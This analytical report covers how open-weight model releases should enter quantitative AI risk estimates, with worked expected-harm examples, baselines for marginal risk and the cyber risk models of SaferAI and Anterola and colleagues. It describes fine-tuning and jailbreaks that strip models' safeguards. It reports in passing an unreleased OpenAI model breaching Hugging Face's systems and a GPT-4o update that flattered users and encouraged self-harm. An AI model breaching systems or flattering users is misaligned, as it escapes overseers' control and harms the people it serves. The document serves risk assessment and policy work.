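# How openness of model weights should enter quantitative AI risk assessment

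## What releasing weights changes, and what a risk estimate contains

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chat app. Quantitative risk assessment estimates how often people will attempt something harmful with a model, how likely they are to succeed, and how much damage will follow. Publishing the weights can raise or lower each of these numbers, and developers of both kinds of model have a financial interest in the results.

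### Weights and what downloading them permits

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of producing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

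Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without permission, on their own or rented machines. They can also examine its internal workings, change it, and pass copies on. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) names the usual ways of changing a model. Quantization stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on smaller hardware, and pruning deletes some of the weights. Fine-tuning, which matters most for risk, trains the model further on a small amount of new data. It can adapt a model to medical note-taking or a minority language, and it can also teach the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

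People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds open models, defines open source as releasing the weights together with the training data and code, so that others can replicate the work. Few prominent releases go that far. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, examined sixteen notable releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the account of the training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Some model families are fully open, such as Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, since an attacker needs only the weights. It matters more for the benefits of openness, because researchers also need the data to trace a bias to its origin or to check whether a model was trained on the test questions.

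Licences vary too. DeepSeek publishes under the permissive MIT licence, while the Chinese company Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from large firms that sell access to its Kimi K3 model. Meta's Llama licence includes an acceptable-use policy. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these terms, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that malicious users can ignore them. A licence may restrain companies, but an assessor should count it as almost no protection against criminals.

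### From internal use to free download

Developers can make a model available in a range of ways, called release conditions, between keeping it private and publishing its weights. The table below follows the levels of access in Bengio and colleagues and adds a row for vetted access.

| Release condition | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing; only the developer runs the model | Google's Flamingo |
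| Vetted access | Selected people test or use the model | Auditors who examine a model before launch |
| Public interface, app only | Type requests into the developer's application | Midjourney v7 |
| Public interface for programmers | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 |
| Public interface with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's servers | GPT-5 |
| Downloadable weights | Run, alter and copy the model anywhere | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
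| Downloadable weights, data and code | Also study and repeat the training | BLOOM |

A model can move down this table quickly. Moonshot AI opened its new model to the public through an app and programming interface in late October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the next day. While a model is available only through an interface, its developer can move it back up the table by restricting access or withdrawing the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer do this reliably.

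Thieves could take the weights of a closed model, which would resemble an open release that nobody had prepared the model for. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. An assessor who compares a closed release with an open one should therefore include some chance that the closed model ends up in the bottom rows.

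### Five properties of open-weight models

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open-weight models. Several of the researchers worked at organisations that publish or host such models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but their list is still a good starting point for either side of the argument because each property produces benefits as well as risks.

*Broader access.* Anyone can obtain the model, and a developer who tries to limit downloads to approved users will struggle to enforce the limit, as Meta found with its first LLaMA model in March 2023. But running a model can require expensive hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running DeepSeek v3 locally takes eight Nvidia H200 processors at about $32,000 each, or $256,000 before the cost of servers. Today's largest models need more processors. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro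 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page (*Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). Even at half a byte each, these fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of ten H200s. Renting machines by the hour lowers the barrier considerably, and small models derived from large ones can run on a personal computer.

*Greater customisability.* Users can fine-tune the model however they like. This differs only in degree from closed models, since some of their developers also sell fine-tuning, on their own servers and terms, and researchers have used those services to remove safeguards too.

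Releasing weights lets users run the model where they want. A hospital can then apply it to patient records without sending them to another company, and a criminal can also keep their use of the model private.

A developer cannot recall model weights after releasing them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over three million times a month and could not be rolled back this way. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but existing copies keep working. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't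 make people adopt it.

The developer of a closed model can monitor the requests that reach its servers. Once the weights are public, the developer by default no longer sees how people use the model. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that many people run open-weight models through commercial hosting companies, which know what models they are serving and could agree with developers to watch for abuse. Monitoring is impossible only when people run the model locally.

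### Which safeguards survive publication

Developers use two kinds of safeguards. Trained-in safeguards are part of the weights. The developer fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests, or removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. External safeguards operate outside the weights, on the developer's servers, and include filters that screen requests and answers, identity checks on customers, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and account bans.

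Releasing a model's weights removes most of the safeguards outside the model itself. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and honest businesses may well want one, but Casper and colleagues point out that a user who has the model can trivially switch the filter off. Account bans and identity checks disappear unless a hosting company imposes its own.

Safeguards trained into a model are still there when its weights are released, so a person who downloads it and asks for help with a crime will at first meet the same refusals as before. But fine-tuning can remove these safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have already tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable them, and they hold that enough further training can undo the protections of any model. On that view, a trained-in safeguard can only make misuse harder, and a numerical assessment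 needs to estimate how much data, skill and computing time an attacker would need to remove it.

Closed models can also be misused. Users find jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around refusals, for both open and closed models. With a closed model, however, a jailbreak still has to get past the filters and monitoring, and the developer can respond once somebody notices it.

### Risk as frequency, probability and damage

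To turn all this into a number, an assessor needs a definition of risk with parts that openness can change. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides risk into scenarios and gives each one three kinds of parameter: how often somebody starts the sequence of events, how probable it is that the sequence runs to its end, and how much harm results. The product of the three is the scenario's expected harm, and the sum over all scenarios is the expected harm of the release. Take an invented case, a year of online extortion attempts against small firms:

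- Weights withheld: 200 attempts × 5% success × $400,000 damage = $4.0 million
- Weights published: 300 attempts × 6% success × $400,000 damage = $7.2 million

Because the factors multiply, a 50 percent rise in attempts and a 20 percent rise in the success rate increase expected harm by 80 percent. Errors multiply too, so an assessor who overestimates two factors by 50 percent each will arrive at more than double the correct total. The $3.2 million difference between the two lines is the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds relative to a stated baseline.

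Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't show how losses are distributed. Ten losses of $400,000 every year and one loss of $4 billion every thousand years both average $4 million a year, but few governments would treat them alike. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes models that assign each step a range of probabilities and damages instead of a single figure. Such a model can also give the chance that harm will exceed a threshold within a set period.

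Most published evidence about dangerous models consists of scores on capability tests. ExploitGym, for instance, has 898 cases drawn from ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel. In each case, an AI agent receives an input that triggers a software flaw and must build a working attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) covers a number of such tests and cautions that they do not estimate the probability of real incidents. In the arithmetic above, a score helps estimate only the success rate, and only loosely, because the number of people who will try and the damage they will do depend on factors outside the test. A model's score is also the same before and after its release, although the release may greatly change its expected harm.

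*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, explains why single scores mislead even as measures of the model alone. A test of hazardous knowledge overstates risk, since a model can score well and still refuse to give out the information. A refusal rate understates risk, since a model that refuses most requests may answer the few that matter. Ratings of the answers' harmfulness cover only the requests the model answered. If publishing the weights lets users remove refusals, the refusal rate loses most of its meaning and the knowledge score comes closer to measuring what an attacker will get.

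Scores can enter an estimate only after someone converts them into probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a study in which Murray showed cybersecurity experts progressively harder tasks that a model could solve, and asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. The answers are probabilities that fit into the equation. Because they are also opinions, an assessment that relies on them should report how much the experts disagreed.

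### Open-weight models in late 2026

These questions matter more because open-weight models are capable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index on 3 December. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, about three months behind the closed frontier, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, led the American open-weight models with 323. Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM), make many of the strongest open-weight models. Meta, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and France's Mistral also publish weights.

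The gap depends heavily on the task. In figures that Amazon (2026) published to promote Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Fable 5.2 by 77.9 to 75.2 on one coding test but gets about half of Fable's score on a test of scientific work, 35.7 against 70.2. The best general model is also not necessarily the most capable in a dangerous field. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on hacking-related tests. An assessor should look for scores in the field where the harm would occur.

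Models this capable are hard to assess mainly because they help both attackers and defenders. Suppose that in the extortion example the published weights also help small firms find and repair their security flaws, so that only 3 percent of the 300 attempts succeed. Expected harm is then $3.6 million, less than if the developer had withheld the model. No similar defence is foreseeable for some other harms, such as synthetic child sexual abuse material, which Casper and colleagues report is now most commonly made with modified open-weight image generators. One release can therefore lower the risk of extortion and raise the risk of abuse imagery, with different victims in each case. Calling the release "safer" or "riskier" would hide this trade-off, so an assessor has to estimate the increases and reductions in risk for each scenario separately before adding anything up.

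## Choosing the comparison: marginal risk and its baselines

The extortion example compared a year with published weights to a year with withheld weights. But the developer could have offered the model through an interface instead, and criminals might already have had a rival's model that was nearly as good. Each of these situations could be the baseline, and each gives a different marginal risk for the same release. People who disagree about the danger of open-weight models often use different baselines without stating them.

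### Six steps for one misuse route

Assessors usually start with a framework that Kapoor and colleagues adapted from threat modelling in computer security. It covers only deliberate misuse, and assessors apply it to one kind of misuse at a time.

1. *Threat identification.* Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who would do so with what resources.
2. *Existing risk.* Establish how much of this harm happens without open-weight models.
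3. *Existing defences.* Describe the technical and legal protections already in place, such as spam filters or criminal penalties.
4. *Evidence of marginal risk.* Show what open-weight models add, given those risks and defences.
5. *Ease of defending.* Estimate how far new or improved defences could offset the addition.
6. *Uncertainty and assumptions.* State what must remain true for the result to hold.

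Kapoor and colleagues worked through the steps for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. The possible attackers range from lone hackers to states. They already had good tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing whether a system can be broken into. They also have a built-in advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to guard against all of them. Defenders respond by layering their protections, running the same detection tools on their own code, and paying outsiders to report flaws.

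On the fourth step, the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with an open-weight model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer. Honest programmers and attackers both ask chatbots to find flaws in code, so a developer who monitors requests will struggle to tell them apart. When the researchers gave ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 the code behind a recent vulnerability, both spotted the problem. Language models were also already helping defenders by extending the coverage of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzer. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, provided that defenders kept their better access to the best tools and invested in using them, and that improved models did not tip the balance sharply towards attackers.

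That conclusion dates from February 2024 and should not be applied to the models of late 2026. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on hacking tests, considered the dual-use risk serious enough to let vetted security partners evaluate the model before it published the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), which Z.ai co-wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise working on AI safety, describes this release. Anyone repeating the exercise now would need new evidence for the fourth step and have to redo the steps on defence, because defenders can use the new models too.

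Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to reach the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people altered without their consent, judging the marginal risk considerable. Here too, the harm did not begin with open-weight models. People had long used Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images with simpler techniques. But fine-tuned open-weight image models let people with no expertise make pictures of a specific person, and they had already done so in several documented incidents. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more practical to act against specially tailored models and the sites and platforms that distribute the images.

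They also graded seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Six of the seven identified their threat clearly, but four of the seven gave no evidence of marginal risk and two gave only part of what the framework requires. A study of biological weapons, for example, did not compare what an untrained person could learn from an open-weight model with what that person could find on the internet. A study of disinformation measured how much cheaper models make it to write propaganda but left out the cost of distributing it, which is probably larger. Only a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material, by Thiel and colleagues, completed all six steps. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. It does not, however, provide enough evidence to show whether openness raises the risk.

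The framework produces a qualitative judgement, but its parts fit the harm equation well. The steps on existing risk and defences give the baseline values for attempts, success rate and damage, the fourth step gives the changes to them, and the last gives the ranges. The paper notes that the framework has no method for weighing benefits against risks, leaves out what would be lost by *not* releasing a model, and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

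### Marginal risk in official reports

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, published a report on open-weight models, as a presidential order had required. NTIA examined marginal benefits as well as marginal risks. Its analysis centered on whether it made sense to target open-weight models specifically rather than address the same risks more broadly. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* sets out three options: restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency advised the government to monitor the models and, for now, not to restrict the availability of their weights.

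This advice rests more on a lack of measurements than on a finding that the risk is low, although people sometimes cite it as such a finding. The agency wrote that even with perfect forecasts of model performance, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024). It therefore preferred to gather more evidence first.

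The first *International AI Safety Report*, from 2025, also uses the term marginal risk. The 2026 edition states that the benefits of releasing weights may outweigh the additional risk. It also warns, as Tse and colleagues note, that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one, even when each release looks acceptable on its own.

### The same release against five baselines

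The extortion example, which uses invented figures, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Expected harm with the weights published was $7.2 million a year, and the table compares that total with five baselines.

| Baseline | Expected harm without the release | Added by publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tools available in 2021 | 150 × 4% × $400,000 = $2.4 million | $4.8 million (200%) |
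| No release: model kept internal | 200 × 5% × $400,000 = $4.0 million | $3.2 million (80%) |
| Public interface all year | 250 × 5.6% × $400,000 = $5.6 million | $1.6 million (29%) |
| Staged release: interface for six months, then weights | Half of $5.6 million + half of $7.2 million = $6.4 million | $0.8 million (12.5%) |
| Rival's similar open-weight model already available | 295 × 6% × $400,000 = $7.08 million | $0.12 million (1.7%) |

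A critic, the developer and a third analyst can call the risk from this release large, small and negligible without any of them making an arithmetical mistake, if each uses a different baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

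The right baseline depends on what the assessor wants to know. A developer deciding what to do next should compare the alternatives it has under current conditions. The middle rows of the table apply only if no rival has published a comparable model. If one has, keeping this model internal would prevent only about $0.12 million of harm, and the $3.2 million figure is irrelevant to the decision. A government that wants to know how much AI has added to extortion altogether needs the comparison with 2021, which is of little use to a developer assessing its own release.

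Published assessments differ in the same way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates attacks first with criminals making no significant use of AI, and then with every attacker in the scenario using it fully. The difference between the two estimates is the contribution of AI as a whole, so it cannot show how much is due to openness. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) instead compares the company's open-weight gpt-oss models with closed models and with open-weight rivals such as DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

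OpenAI's researchers gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because the company could not meaningfully intervene after releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues conclude from the same fact that developers should set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models. OpenAI's argument is strongest when the existing models are also open-weight. A rival's closed model may offer the same dangerous help, but its developer can later fix or withdraw it. An assessor who treats that model as a permanent part of the baseline will understate the risk that an irreversible release adds.

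### How much protection an interface gives

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that comparing open models with closed ones makes the closed ones look safer than they are. It cites researchers who removed a closed model's safeguards through a commercial fine-tuning service for less than twenty cents. Restricting downloads therefore still leaves a way to remove safeguards. This is a fair criticism of any assessment that assumes little or no misuse of closed models through an interface, because that assumption exaggerates the marginal risk of publishing the weights.

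Closed models only partly share this weakness, though. A closed developer can inspect a customer's training examples, test the altered model and refuse to offer fine-tuning for its most dangerous models, and its filters and account bans still apply. Nobody has these options with downloaded weights. Tse and colleagues add that a skilled team can publish a version without safeguards that ordinary users can run without doing the difficult work themselves.

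Suppose fine-tuning removes refusals equally well through a closed developer's interface and on published weights, but the closed developer stops 60 percent of abusive customers before they do any damage. Among attackers who use fine-tuning, the interface would then lead to 40 percent as much harm as the published weights. If the developer stopped only 10 percent, the figure would be 90 percent, and Gomes would be nearly right about that group. The argument therefore depends largely on how well closed developers monitor their fine-tuning customers, and an assessor should ask them for evidence of it.

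Gomes also argues that restricting access moves risk elsewhere, because people turn to informal channels and to providers under weaker rules. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past US export controls, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show that people get around restrictions, but neither shows that a criminal who is denied one model will find another just as useful. Even so, an assessor who uses the "no release" baseline has to say what people would use instead and how soon they could get it.

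### Agreeing on a baseline

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use different baselines, including human performance, whereas traditional safety management starts from the severity and likelihood of harm. A baseline of "existing AI" is also ambiguous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that it could include a company's own earlier models or only its competitors' models, and that it might or might not include models competitors are expected to release soon.

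Anyone who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can pick one that suits their interests. A company that wants to publish weights can make the added risk look small by comparing its model with the most dangerous one already available, while a company that sells access to closed models, and would gain from restrictions on open ones, can compare the same release with a world in which nobody has such a model. Assessors can prevent this by fixing the baselines before testing and reporting the result against each one.

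Measuring a rival's risk is also difficult. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, explain that a company may have to rely on the rival's own publications, which can exaggerate performance or use tests that are not comparable. The company may also be unable to see all of the rival's safeguards. These problems are smaller when the rival's model is open-weight, because anyone with enough computing power can download it and run the same tests on both models. Outsiders can therefore check a baseline of named, downloadable models more easily than one of closed models.

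### How small increases accumulate

Suppose each new release raises risk by 4 percent compared with the level after the previous release. Risk is then about 22 percent higher after five releases (1.04⁵ ≈ 1.22) and has roughly doubled after 18. Most tests of dangerous capabilities would have trouble telling a 4 percent increase from none, so all 18 developers might honestly report no meaningful change.

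*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. It describes judging each open-weight release against the previous one as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

But whether these increases compound depends on how the 4 percent was measured. If five interchangeable models each add 4 percent over the same baseline, the total increase may be little more than 4 percent, because an attacker needs only one of them. An assessor cannot add up published increases without knowing the baseline for each. Some releases may also reduce risk by helping defenders. If four releases each raise risk by 4 percent and a fifth lowers it by 5 percent, total risk ends up about 11 percent higher.

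A moving baseline also makes the order of releases matter too much. In the last row of the table, the rival that published first accounts for almost all of the increase, and the developer that followed accounts for almost none. If they had published in the opposite order, their figures would be swapped. If companies may also count models they expect from competitors, two companies can each excuse their own release by pointing to the other's plans. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies could then behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

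Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker employed at five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at its mine, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five operators liable.

A similar dispute about AI developers appears in the discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong post that attacks the idea of marginal risk as an excuse for unacceptable risk-taking. The post assumes that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disagreed, giving the example of three developers who are each independently 80 percent likely to cause the bad outcome. Together they make it 99.2 percent likely, and without one of them it is still 96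 percent likely. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The commenter's arithmetic is right, but it also shows why a low marginal risk is poor reassurance when the total is very high.

### Company rules that refer to rivals

Several developers have written comparisons with rivals into their safety policies. Williams and colleagues examined the thirteen policies published by October 2025 and found that at least six referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. Companies revise these policies often, so the wording needs checking before anyone relies on it.

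Anthropic's policy of May 2025 says the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes one of the policy's danger thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows a similar step only if OpenAI first confirms that the situation has really changed, announces the adjustment publicly, judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems.

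The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework dropped a sentence that made adoption of its protocols depend partly on what others did. It still allows weaker protection for a model whose abilities are not meaningfully different from those of less secure public models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) interprets the framework as allowing the company to justify deployment by comparison with competitors. Microsoft compares its models with tools including "currently available open-weights models", and Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search.

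Meta's rule depends most heavily on the baseline. A Meta model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. On a literal reading, once two developers have equally dangerous models, neither model can reach the threshold.

Open-weight releases are especially likely to trigger these clauses, since users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer is then easy to keep, because almost any monitored interface is more protective than a downloadable model. If closed developers relax their safeguards in response to an open release, the estimate of that release's marginal risk should include the resulting harm, although the closed developers share responsibility for it.

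According to Williams and colleagues, relaxing safeguards leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For accidents, such as a model giving dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people using that model, whatever other models are available.

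Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. But no airline could persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had more passenger deaths. With AI, where regulation is weaker, comparing developers with their rivals can let the least careful one set the standard for everyone.

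### Fixed dates and running totals

One answer is to fix the baseline at a past date, so that rivals' new releases don't change it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, does this for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second of three risk tiers if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

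Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a pre-AI baseline from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. They worry that a shift towards post-AI baselines will let total risk become unacceptable while every new model looks safe. They recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about risk factors, and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

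Fixing the baseline at a past date, such as 2021, has its own drawbacks. As models improve, all the strong ones will far exceed the tools of 2021, and the comparison will no longer help distinguish one release from another. It also gets harder to carry out, because researchers need a comparison group working without AI, and both the volunteers and the internet they search have changed since 2021.

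It is therefore better to report two figures, the harm a release adds to the world as it stands and the running total since a fixed date. In the extortion example, expected harm was $2.4 million with the tools of 2021. It had reached $7.08 million by the time the rival's model was out, and the new release takes it to $7.2 million. The developer would report that its release adds $0.12 million and that the total is now three times its 2021 level. The first figure alone would leave out most of the increase since 2021, which happened before this release.

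The total can change over time. Tse and colleagues tie the acceptable level of risk to society's ability to withstand harm, so better defences could justify a higher threshold. They also ask developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have shifted it. But no developer can keep such an account alone, because it requires figures from all the other developers. A government agency could collect these figures under the monitoring policy that NTIA recommended, if developers used the same starting date and categories of harm.

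## Putting openness into the expected-harm equation

Once an assessor has fixed a baseline, they have to decide how to include openness in the calculation. The most detailed public risk model of AI-assisted cybercrime has no term for openness, while a more recent model uses a multiplier for each release condition. To see which attackers gain most from a release, an assessor has to estimate access separately for each group of attackers.

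### SaferAI's model of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* in December 2025. The paper estimates the yearly damage from nine kinds of attack, each defined by the attacker, the target and the method. The least capable attackers are amateurs who trick employees with fake emails. Slightly more capable criminals steal data with purchased passwords, or break into networks and sell the access. Better-organised groups knock services offline or hold small and large companies to ransom. The remaining scenarios are sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, and espionage by the most capable states.

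The model follows the harm equation but splits frequency in two, which gives four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers broke the probability of success down further using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to others. They assumed that an attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so they multiplied the probabilities of the steps. Small improvements at each step therefore compound. In a five-step attack, raising the chance of success at each step from 70 to 80 percent raises the overall chance from 17 percent (0.7⁵) to 33 percent (0.8⁵).

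For the no-AI baseline, the researchers used figures from police forces, government agencies and security companies. Many of these figures were two or three years old, from before AI use spread among criminals. The researchers then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. One set of results represents the best models of October 2025, which solved 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench. Another represents a model that can solve every problem in both tests.

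To turn test scores into values for the factors, the researchers recruited nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty, giving a best guess, a plausible range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. The experts then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and answered again. Because this process takes weeks or months, the researchers surveyed experts for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

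A simulation combined the estimates by repeatedly picking one expert at random, drawing a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplying the values. The results form a distribution of expected yearly damage, which shows both the average and how uncertain the experts were.

In seven of the nine scenarios, risk was higher with the best models of 2025 than without AI, and it rose most for amateur phishing. Risk was higher still with a model that solved both tests. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

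In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated risk fell with 2025 models. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which alone lowers an average that depends on a few very large values, so at least part of the fall is probably an artefact of those ranges.

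The simulated experts also estimated less risk than the human ones. In the scenario that both groups estimated, their probabilities were within 6 percent of the human figures on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore understate the danger. But the researchers left out any response by defenders, which could make the estimates too high. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

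### The missing access term

SaferAI's researchers assumed that attackers have complete access to a model's dangerous capabilities, either by bypassing a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. Their estimates are therefore the same whether a model is closely guarded or free to download.

The researchers acknowledge this and suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. They omitted this factor because people can still jailbreak even leading closed models, which suggests that determined attackers can access most capabilities. That simplification is fair for a well-funded ransomware group. It is less convincing for amateur phishers, who may give up after a few refusals or a banned account, and AI increased risk most in the amateur phishing scenario.

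An access factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds. Suppose organised groups cause $10 billion of damage a year without AI and would cause $13 billion if they all had unrestricted use of a new model. If 40 percent of the groups obtain it, and those groups are typical of the rest, expected damage is $10 billion + 0.4 × $3 billion = $11.2 billion. Multiplying the whole $13 billion by 0.4 would give $5.2 billion, which wrongly implies that restricting the model would prevent crimes the groups already commit without it.

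Access can also be partial. Take an attack with three steps, each of which an attacker completes half the time without AI and 80 percent of the time with unrestricted help. The whole attack succeeds 12.5 percent of the time without AI (0.5³) and 51.2 percent of the time with it (0.8³). An attacker who often meets refusals might get half of the improvement on each step, and so complete each one 65 percent of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 27.5 percent of the time, and the attacker gets only 39 percent of the possible gain. An assessor should therefore measure effective access as the share of the uplift that attackers obtain, which can be quite different from the share of harmful requests that a model answers.

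### One multiplier for each release condition

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out to find danger thresholds that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could share. Two of them work at Brown University and at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. They took the form of their equation from SaferAI's work and added an exposure multiplier, *s*, for the way a developer releases a model:

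added harm under a release condition = *s* × added harm through a public interface

A public interface has a multiplier of 1 by definition. The table shows the paper's multipliers and the cyber harm it calculates for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

| Release condition | Multiplier, from least to most skilled attackers | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
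| Downloadable weights | 2.00 for all | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1.00 for all | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.60 to 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access for vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The calculation starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divided this sum among ten kinds of attack and five tiers of attacker. For each kind, they multiplied the number of extra attempts from AI by the success rate and the damage. In their figures for phishing, criminals make 80 million attempts a year and AI adds 20 percent. If 12 percent of the extra attempts succeed and each costs the victim $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. For attacks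 on large companies, they used a 60 percent success rate because Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six out of ten runs.

The figure for downloadable weights is twice the figure for a public interface because the researchers set the multiplier at 2, so the difference isn't evidence that openness doubles the harm. A multiplier of 1.2 would have given $81.5 billion, and 5 would have given $339.5 billion.

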